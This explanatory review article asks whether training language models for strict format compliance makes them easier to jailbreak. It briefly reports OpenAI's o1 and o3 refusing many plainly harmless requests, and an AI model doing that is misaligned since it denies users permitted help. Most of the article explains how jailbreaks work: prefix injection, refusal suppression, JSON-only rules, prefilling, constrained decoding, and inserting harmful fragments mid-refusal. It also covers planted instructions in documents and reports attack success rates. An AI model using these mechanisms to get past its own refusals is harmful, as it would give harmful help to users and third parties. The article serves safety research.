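# Does training strict format compliance make language models easier to jailbreak?

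## What strict format compliance is and how models acquire it

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers train these models to follow instructions about the form of the answer, such as a word limit or a data format that other software can read. They also train them to decline requests for harmful help. Most prompts involve only one of these behaviors. When a prompt involves both, they can conflict, and researchers disagree about whether more intensive training on format makes models less reliable at declining harmful requests.

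Suppose an employee asks a model to forge a doctor's note and requires the whole answer to be a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text format of named fields and values that programs exchange) with three fields: the doctor's name, the diagnosis and the dates of absence. The model should decline. It could break the format and apologize in an ordinary sentence, fill in the fields as asked, or refuse within the format by returning a valid JSON object whose three values state that it will not invent a medical certificate. A program that tests only for valid JSON and the three fields would reject the apology but accept both the forged note and the formatted refusal.

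### Constraints that a program can check

The demand for three JSON fields is a verifiable constraint, a rule about the output that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that each contain at least one such constraint. The constraints come in 25 types, including word counts, forbidden words, JSON output, all lower case, a set closing phrase and a ban on commas. A plain text comparison can wrongly fail a response, for example when a model told to end an email with a certain postscript puts the postscript in bold. IFEval therefore reports both a strict score and a loose one, which strips out bold marks and the first or last line before checking again. On the strict score, GPT-4 met every constraint in 77% of the prompts in late 2023.

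By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most of them had overfitted to its 25 rules. On IFBench, which tests 58 new constraints, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. A high IFEval score is therefore stronger evidence that a model follows those 25 rules than that it follows instructions in general.

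Some verifiable constraints dictate how a response begins. One type of IFEval instruction tells the model to repeat the request word for word and write nothing before it. Prefix injection similarly asks the model to begin its answer with a given phrase, though the model can decline. A checking program would handle both rules the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a request for an agreeable opening phrase as a standard example of an attack on safety training.

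Other rules need a reader. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, separate hard constraints, which simple rules or code can verify, from soft constraints, which require a judgement about meaning, such as whether the style is right. They count only length, format and keyword rules as hard, and a second language model judges everything else. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$, with hard constraints $C_h$ and soft constraints $C_s$, their check is

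$$\text{VERIF}(x, y) = F\big(\text{Code}(y, C_h),\ \text{LLM}(y, C_s)\big)$$

Each of the two inner terms is 1 if the response meets all the constraints of its kind and 0 otherwise. $F$ combines them, and in the experiments it is their average. Code checks the hard constraints and a model judges the soft ones because each is more accurate on its own kind. In a test where the checker had to pick the better of two responses, code alone was right 61% of the time when the fault was in a hard constraint and 13% when it was in a soft one. The judging model alone was right 32% and 48% of the time, respectively.

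If the doctor's note request includes one soft constraint, that the wording be formal, then under the formula a formal refusal in plain prose scores 0 on the code term and 1 on the soft term, or 0.5 overall. The forged note and the formatted refusal both score 1. If the soft constraint is instead that the diagnosis be plausible, the formatted refusal drops to 0.5 and only the forged note still scores 1. A reward for hard constraints alone therefore penalises only refusals that break the format, while soft constraints about content can penalise any refusal.

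Strict format compliance means meeting every verifiable constraint in a request, whatever the request is about. This becomes a problem when the request is harmful.

### Asked, trained or enforced

A structured output is a response that has to fit a schema, a formal description of the fields and the types of value they may hold. A model may produce one correctly for three reasons, which discussions of the subject often conflate. The prompt may have asked for the format. Training may have made the model prone to follow such requests. Or the decoder, the software that picks each word from the model's predictions, may have made any other output impossible.

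OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports separate results for schema training and for enforcement in the decoder. A version of GPT-4o trained to understand complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark. Developers needed more reliability than that, so OpenAI added enforcement in the decoder and reached 100%. An older GPT-4 model scored under 40%, but the two models differ in much besides schema training, so the gap does not measure the effect of that training. Asking alone is the weakest of the three methods. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model instructions and two examples but no enforcement, and found this less reliable than every enforcement tool they tested, especially on complicated schemas.

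Commercial services tend to combine these methods. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs*, its service adds a hidden instruction that explains the format and also enforces the schema in the decoder, but a safety refusal takes precedence over both.

The distinction matters because the question is about training. An attack that works because the decoder rules out the words of a refusal should also work on a model that had no format training, so its success is not evidence that format training makes models easier to jailbreak. A rise in harmful answers after format training, measured with an unconstrained decoder, is much better evidence.

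### How a decoder enforces a format

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The decoder picks a token, appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over these steps:

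$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so the first words of a response strongly influence the rest, even when someone else writes those first words (called prefilling).

At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required grammar. For example, suppose a toy model with a five-token vocabulary is about to write the first token of its reply to the request for a doctor's note. The probabilities are invented.

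| Token | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| { | 0.12 | 1 | 0.75 |
| {" | 0.04 | 1 | 0.25 |
| } | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

A JSON object must start with an opening brace, so the mask is 1 for the two tokens that begin with one and 0 for the rest. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by its mask value, then divides the remaining probabilities, 0.12 and 0.04, by their total of 0.16 so that they sum to one. This reduces the model's probability of beginning with an apology from 72% to zero.

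Geng and colleagues' algorithm repeats this for each token. It updates the grammar with the output so far, computes a new mask, gets the model's scores, applies the mask and samples a token, stopping when the model emits an end marker. The mask has to change at every step because the valid tokens change. For example, after an opening brace and half a field name, a second brace would be an error. Welleck and colleagues point out that where only one token is valid, the software can write it without running the model. The model's inclination to refuse can't affect the output at those positions.

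The grammar restricts only the form of the output and permits nearly any word inside a quoted text value. "Sorry" therefore becomes available again a few tokens later, and the model can still refuse within the format if the schema has a free-text field. Constrained decoding also leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, so the toy model goes back to apologising 72% of the time once the mask is removed. Training changes the weights themselves, so its effects can't be switched off in this way.

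### How models learn to comply and to refuse

Format compliance usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model simply continues whatever it receives, and may follow a question with pages of loosely related facts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the stage that teaches formatting and the basis of instruction following. The objective is the same as in the initial training, except that it covers only the answer and not the prompt. The model learns to imitate the answers, so if every request for JSON in the data comes with a JSON answer, it will tend to answer such requests in JSON. If none of those requests is harmful, the data don't show whether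 the model should answer a harmful one in JSON or refuse it. Developers can later repeat the process on a model that has already had safety training, for example to teach it a company's report template. This is called benign fine-tuning when the added data contain nothing harmful.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by trial and error instead of imitation. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented model of the same name. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces it with a checking function, which works equally well for mathematics problems and verifiable constraints. The model samples several answers to a prompt, the function checks each one, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that passed, often repeating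 the process many times on the same prompts. Lambert notes that a model learns nothing from a prompt it always passes or always fails, because the method relies on differences between the model's own attempts. He also lists reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, that receive a small extra reward for placing their reasoning between set markers, so format rewards are also used well outside instruction-following training.

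Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR to output constraints, with 16 sampled answers per prompt and often several constraints at once. The reward for an answer adds up the results of the individual checks:

$$\text{reward} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{check}_i \cdot \text{multiplier}_i \cdot \text{weight}_i$$

No term in the sum concerns the task itself or whether it is harmful. The training raised the scores of a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. It also changed the models' priorities. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, many models favour the recipe, but models with this training tend to favour the rule. One trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

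That loss of quality may be avoidable. Peng and colleagues rewarded soft constraints as well as hard ones, and their model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. But they started from an earlier and weaker stage of the same model family, so the cause of the difference is unclear. These results concern requests such as recipes. A model that follows a word rule even when it makes a recipe worse might also follow a JSON rule when it should refuse, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

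Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It uses much the same methods as format training, with example answers that decline and comparisons that rank the refusal as the better answer. A few lines of code can check whether an answer is valid JSON, but people, or models standing in for them, have to judge harm because it depends on what the request is for and what the answer would enable. Developers can therefore produce format rewards easily, in bulk and with few errors, while rewards for refusing well take more work to produce and are noisier.

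### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input or setting that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues divide jailbreak methods into those that transform the prompt, for example by encoding it or adding an instruction, and those that change the system's configuration, including how it decodes. Prefix injection is a prompt method, while constrained decoding attacks change the configuration and may leave the wording of the request untouched.

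Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts at each:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ at request } i \text{ satisfies the judge}\big]$$

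The result depends on the judge, on the number of attempts and on the requests, and each of these varies from study to study.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) can depend almost entirely on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three small open models. The ASR was 96.0% when the judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. A phrase-matching judge would likewise count a JSON object with three empty fields as a successful attack, because it contains no apology.

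More attempts per request also raise the ASR. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the 392 from a published comparison in which an attack with 392 responses per request to choose from scored 89% and a rival with only one scored 31%. They also sampled Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times per request at a high randomness setting, without any jailbreak, and got an ASR of 83%.

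One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set on the first try with no attack, probably more because the prompts are mild than because the models are unsafe.

ASRs from different studies are for these reasons not directly comparable, and a model with 40% in one paper may well be safer than a model with 20% in another. The most informative comparison takes one model before and after format training and holds the requests, the judge and the number of attempts fixed. Even that can mislead. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

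$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. Format training changes how answers look, so it could shift a judge's error rates, and with them the ASR, while the model's willingness to help with harm stayed exactly where it was.

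### Three answers

Researchers have given three main answers to whether format training makes models easier to jailbreak. The first is that following instructions and refusing harmful requests compete, so strengthening instruction following tends to weaken refusal. The second is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, a problem called shallow safety alignment, so anything that changes those tokens, including format training, can undo it. The third is that instruction following and refusal can be trained separately, so a model can learn to follow a format exactly while deciding separately whether to provide the content.

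## The case that obeying instructions and refusing harm compete

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that a chat model's training objectives of continuing text, following instructions and refusing harm can conflict, and that an attacker can write a prompt for which the other objectives override refusal. They called this failure competing objectives, and it is the main reason to suspect that training a model to obey format rules could make it easier to jailbreak.

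### How a harmless rule can defeat a refusal

Prefix injection, which asks a model to begin its response with a given phrase, shows the mechanism most clearly. The request is harmless by itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. If the phrase signals agreement, a refusal very rarely follows it in ordinary text, so the model's pretraining pushes it to continue with an answer.

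In refusal suppression, the prompt forbids the usual wording of a refusal. When the model follows this rule, it lowers the probability of those words and instead produces a word more likely to begin an answer. Wei and colleagues add style rules, such as a ban on long words, which conflict with the formal language models usually use to refuse. None of these rules mentions harm, and most are verifiable constraints.

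Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. Their example is the method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which rewards answers that people prefer, penalises the model for drifting far from the base model, and also scores it on predicting ordinary text. A refusal in an unusual place may earn the reward but lowers the model's score on the other two counts. A larger model faces the same trade-off, so they expected that scale alone would not solve the problem. Their argument shows that training penalises these refusals, but not that the penalty is too large for more safety training to overcome.

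Their other explanation for jailbreaks, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the initial training does. A large model may learn an encoding such as Base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols) from web text but never see an encoded harmful request in safety training. The model then answers because it never learned to refuse that kind of input, not because its objectives compete.

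JSON fits both explanations, since Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats such as JSON under mismatched generalization but also test a JSON-only rule as one of their style rules, which they class under competing objectives. If JSON requests succeed because the safety data contained few refusals in JSON, developers can add some, and more format training need not make the model easier to jailbreak. If they succeed because the model has learned to put following the format ahead of refusing, more format training could make it easier to jailbreak.

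### The 2023 experiment

In late April and early May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data (red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults). Examples like these had informed the models' safety training, so the models should have been good at refusing them. The researchers also had GPT-4 write a larger set of requests, kept the 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly, and used those to check the three strongest attacks.

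They read every response and classified it as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the request, or unclear. If a model answered a question about a bomb with instructions for a bath bomb, they counted the response as unclear. They did not grade the answers for quality. With each attack they also asked one harmless question, to see whether the model could still answer anything under those instructions. All three models answered it correctly under every rule in the table below, so confusion alone does not explain their refusals. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that drew a harmful answer.

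| Instruction added to the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Open with an agreeable phrase | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Open with a neutral greeting | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against refusal wording | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short words, no punctuation | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| JSON only | 28% | 34% | 9% |

GPT-4 gave 7 harmful answers when the prompt asked for an agreeable opening and 2 in a control that asked for a neutral greeting. Both prompts dictated the opening, so the extra harmful answers came from what the agreeable phrase meant. A second control inverted the rules against refusal wording so that they invited apologies, which eliminated the harmful answers. A long list of rules is therefore not enough by itself to distract a model from the harm.

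Wei and colleagues ran no matching control for the style rules, so the 34% for JSON on GPT-4 could come from competing objectives, a shortage of JSON refusals in the safety data, or both.

Competition alone also doesn't predict how uneven Claude's results are. Claude answered none of the 32 requests when told to begin with an agreeable opening, 5 under the rules against refusal wording, and 8 under the short-words rule. Perhaps its safety training covered some attacks and missed others, as Wei and colleagues suspected from its resistance to role-play attacks.

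Each percentage rests on one response per request, with randomness turned off, so more attempts would probably raise them.

Combined attacks did far better than any single rule. One attack combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, style rules, an encoded request and other elements. It drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the 32 requests and from Claude on 81%. On the larger set, the rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. But encoding exploits mismatched generalization, so these results are poor evidence for competing objectives in particular.

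### What has changed since

The three models are long out of date, and newer ones resist known attacks better. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and counted an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the original question. Success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly within a model family.

They have not fallen to zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers, Fable 5.1 gave 1,282 and Fable 5 gave 620, counting only those that at least four of five judge models confirmed. One part of the campaign ran only at partial scale against Fable 5, so that model's count may be too low. The models differed in their resistance to persuasion.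 Neither of these results isolates the effect of format rules, so they don't show how far the figures in the table above would have fallen by now.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a rough view of the conflict. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases where a model under refusal-suppression rules wrote that the request was harmful and that a plain refusal would break the rules, and went back and forth between the two points, sometimes in what looked like an endless loop. These cases fit the competing-objectives account well, but there are only a handful of them, with no count of how often this happens.

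Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, offer a better controlled test. From WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, they picked 154 that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused when asked without the answer options. They then gave the model the multiple-choice versions and, as a proxy for refusal, measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I". That word opened 99.5% of the model's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut the probability from about 0.5 to about 0.05, while a sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The result held for three wordings of the instruction, and Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

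So a format instruction can still keep a fairly recent small model from refusing, though this instruction is an extreme case, because a model that replies with a single letter can't express a refusal.

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for this competition inside the model. They switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that pushed the output most strongly towards the answer letters. In Llama, this raised the probability of a refusal opening from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter and starting a refusal therefore seem to compete in Llama. But the probability remained far below the 0.5 measured without the format instruction, and in Qwen the refusals did not return.

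### Are better instruction followers easier to jailbreak?

If obeying a rule can displace a refusal, then models that obey rules more reliably should refuse less often when the two conflict. It helps to write down what this prediction assumes. Let $f$ be the probability that a model obeys the format rule in a harmful request, $r_0$ the probability that it refuses if it ignores the rule, and $r_1$ the probability that it refuses if it obeys. Then

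$$P(\text{refusal}) = (1 - f)\, r_0 + f\, r_1$$

With invented values of $r_0 = 0.95$ and $r_1 = 0.30$, format training that raises $f$ from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts refusals from 69% to 43%. If $r_1$ were 0.90, because the model had learned to refuse within the format, the same training would only cut refusals from 93% to 91%. The prediction also fails if training raises obedience on harmless requests but leaves $f$ unchanged on harmful ones. Comparing two models tests the prediction only if their safety training is very similar, which is rare.

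The 2023 results give the prediction little support. GPT-4 was the more capable model, yet it gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo under three of the four attacks in the table: prefix injection (7 against 9), refusal suppression (8 against 9) and the short-words rule (7 against 22). It gave more only under the JSON rule (11 against 9). However, GPT-4 had also been given extensive safety training, which could have hidden a real effect of better instruction following.

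The combined attack succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This gap is weaker support than it appears, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand the prompt and failed the harmless question under that attack too.

Later studies found the same kind of protection in weak models. Huang and colleagues report that smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they could not follow complex instructions, so their output did not answer the request. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) gives weak instruction following as the main reason its attack failed on weak models. Leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, were highly vulnerable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted, but they also refused many plainly harmless requests. Incompetence protects a model only from attacks that are too hard for it to follow. Starting a reply with a fixed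 phrase is easy, so weak models should not be protected from attacks that use simple format rules.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are easier to attack. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), models that produced better travel plans, articles and code were also more likely to take harmful actions under attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of a large public competition, found little or no consistent relation between capability and attack success. o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks succeeded at substantially different rates. Capability is also a loose proxy for instruction following, and these attacks were not mainly about format.

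### Which instruction wins

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) treats competing-objectives jailbreaks as a priority problem, in which the model follows the user's explicit rules over a safety rule that should rank higher. If that is correct, it would help to know how well models rank instructions when nothing harmful is at stake.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *JSONSchemaBench*, tested this with pairs of verifiable constraints that no response could satisfy together, such as all capitals and all lower case. The study combined 100 ordinary tasks with six such pairs and gave each constraint priority in turn, making 1,200 prompts. The constraint with priority went in the system message, which developers control, and the other went in the user's message. Given one constraint alone, the six models tested followed it 75%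 to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, the models followed the one with priority only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

Often the constraint mattered more than its rank. Geng and colleagues measured each model's preference between constraints $c_1$ and $c_2$ when the prompt gave neither priority:

$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_{c_1} - R_{c_2}}{R_{c_1} + R_{c_2}}$$

$R$ is the share of responses that obey a constraint, so CB (constraint bias) is 0 for a model with no preference and 1 or −1 for a model that always picks the same side. A model that chose lower case 80% of the time and capitals 10% of the time would have a bias of 0.78 towards lower case. The measured biases often exceeded 0.5. All six models favoured lower case, more sentences and leaving out keywords. Their length preferences differed, with Qwen-7B strongly preferring answers under 50 words and Llama-8B preferring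 answers over 300.

This counts against a simple version of the competition view, in which instruction following is a single tendency that training strengthens or weakens. If a rule requiring capitals and a rule requiring lower case influence models so differently, a refusal probably also fares differently against different rules, and training on word limits might not change whether a model refuses or follows a JSON schema. However, models that prioritize instructions this badly can't be relied on to put a safety rule first just because a developer told them to.

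The model that was better at following single instructions was not better at prioritizing conflicting ones. On the simpler prompts, GPT-4o followed a single constraint 91% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 85%, but across all the conflicts, GPT-4o obeyed the higher-priority constraint 41% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 46%. Training can probably improve this. In the minority of cases where either model mentioned the conflict, it almost never obeyed the lower-priority constraint, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on instruction priority. They did not test safety rules, and a refusal backed by heavy safety training may well be harder to override than a rule about capital letters.

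*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) compares different sizes within one model family, which removes some of the confusion in comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The researchers studied models that generate training data by asking and answering questions about documents. They planted an instruction in the middle of each passage and measured how often the answering model followed it instead of doing the requested task. When the request was for a summary and the planted text forbade summaries, Qwen3-1.7B followed the planted text 26% of the time, Qwen3-4B 74% and Qwen3-32B 95%. The smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. The effect depended on the planted text conflicting with the request. When the request was a factual question, Qwen3-32B followed the same planted rule only 34% of the time.

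Compliance with planted demands for JSON ranged from 31% to 98% across six models and did not rise steadily with size. For Qwen3-32B, it was 67% when the request was for a summary and 10% when the request was to structure the information. The finding that larger models were easier to divert from their task therefore doesn't extend to format rules, the kind of instruction at issue here.

The same experiment shows that obeying instructions and refusing requests don't always compete. When the planted text told the models to refuse, all six did so nearly every time, although the requests were harmless. They refused because they were following instructions. Alimaskina and colleagues used no harmful requests, so their results can't show how planted text would affect refusals that come from safety training.

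### Does format training cause the weakness?

The main objection to the competition view is that successful attacks show that a format instruction can override a refusal, but not that format training made this possible. The experiments with format rules described so far changed only the prompt or switched off parts of a finished model. None compared a model before and after format training. GPT-4 may have followed the JSON rule instead of refusing because of training on formats, because of general instruction training that had little to do with formats, or because its safety data lacked refusals in JSON. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were proprietary.

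A model's decision to comply with a harmful request may determine whether it follows a format, rather than the other way round. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave models conversations with 64 earlier exchanges, half of them harmful, in which every answer began with the same phrase, and then made a new harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B copied a neutral opening in 87% of its refusals and an agreeable one in 52%, so it could adopt the format and still refuse. Gemma-4-31B copied the agreeable opening in 52% of its harmful answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that Gemma adopts the format only once it has decided to comply. If so, making the model better at following formats need not change that decision. However, the models were copying a pattern from examples, and they might treat an explicit formatting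 rule differently.

Dai and Patel also compared successive training stages of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which gives more direct evidence about cause. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless exchanges in which the assistant simply helped made the model more willing to answer a harmful request. By their fitted equation, 32 such exchanges multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.4. The effect was too small to detect after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It did not return after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

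In the formula above, format training could plausibly raise $f$, the probability that a model obeys the rule. How much harm that does depends on $r_1$, the probability that the model still refuses after obeying, which depends largely on safety training. Prefilling doesn't require the model to obey a rule, because someone else writes the opening of its response. If the model then gives a harmful answer, how well it follows instructions can't explain that weakness.

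## The case that shallow safety training is to blame

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that prefilling works because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's response. They called this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, anything that controls those tokens can defeat the training, whether an attacker writes them, a decoder restricts them or a prompt dictates them. This would be true whether or not the model had been through format training.

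### Where safety training changes a model

Safety-trained models of the time began most refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with one of two phrases of refusal or apology, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with a single phrase.

Qi and colleagues then took the base models, which had no safety training, and prefilled their responses with the start of a refusal. This cut the share of instructions that got a harmful response from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the wording of the prefill. The models had already learned from ordinary text that a sentence that begins by declining usually goes on declining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

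To find out whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base model one token at a time. They needed harmful answers for this, which the safety-trained models would rarely write, so they got them from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$ in an answer, they gave both models the request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<k}$, and measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

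$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $\pi$ is the probability each model gives to that token. The result is 0 when the predictions are identical and large when the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that are improbable under the base model.

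In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A little way into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same next words as a model with no safety training. The comparison covers only two pairs of small models, both now old, but researchers still build on it. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for instance, treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

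### How a forced opening defeats a refusal

The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer $h$ is the product of two factors:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\le k} \mid x) \cdot P(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the opening $k$ tokens, and the second is the probability that it continues from there. Refusal training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. When an attacker prefills the opening, the first factor becomes 1, so the product equals the second factor.

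The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. We assume that every response starts with either a refusal or an affirmative opening, and that a response with an affirmative opening is harmful unless the model refuses immediately afterwards.

| | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at the first token | 10% | 99% |
| Refuses after an affirmative opening | 3% | 4% |
| Harmful answer when the model writes the opening | 87% | 1% |
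| Harmful answer when an attacker writes the opening | 97% | 96% |

The safety-trained model's 1% rate of harmful answers is its 1% chance of not refusing at the start multiplied by its 96% chance of not refusing later. If testers always let the models write their own openings, they would see harmful answers fall from 87% to 1% and conclude that the training had worked. But the training makes almost no difference once an attacker writes the opening. If we count only refusing and not refusing as outcomes, the KL divergence between these models is about 2.2 at the first token and 0.002 after the opening, which is the pattern Qi and colleagues found.

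The remaining 1% also matters, because a user who asks often enough will eventually get a response that happens not to open with a refusal. This is how Qi and colleagues explain jailbreaks that use repeated sampling. The high attack success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues got from 50 plain attempts per request may be an example.

Real models are less extreme than the invented one. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was forced to begin its reply with 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40. It levels off well below 100%, but the base model reached only 68.6% without any forcing, so the chat model's safety training was probably giving little protection after 40 tokens.

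Training can also shift the opening tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model's predictions changed most at the first few positions, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six weight updates. The result shows how quickly further training can undo a refusal that depends on a few tokens, but because the data was deliberately harmful, it does not show what format data would do.

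### Why the training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training stays shallow because of the data developers use. People who write example refusals decline from the first word, and wouldn't naturally write half a harmful answer before refusing to finish it. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores responses that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

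Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that comes from the arithmetic of training. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log p$ for each token of the example answer, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score is $p - 1$, so tokens that the model already expects produce very little change. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. Training pushes that word's score up with a force of 0.98. Two or three words later the sentence is plainly a refusal, the base model gives the next word 0.95, and the force is down to 0.05. (These numbers are invented as well.)

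They prove that updates concentrate on the early tokens, in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, if the base model becomes nearly certain of every later token. Real models meet that condition only loosely. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled around 0.5. The proof therefore describes a tendency and does not rule out some learning at later positions.

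The same reasoning led Lyu and colleagues to an attack that cannot be explained by safety training being only "a few tokens deep". They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both gave harmful content more than 75% of the time. Since these responses had begun with a proper refusal, the attack cannot have worked by displacing the refusal from the opening. They conclude that the underlying problem is the model's tendency to continue whatever text comes immediately before, at any point in the response.

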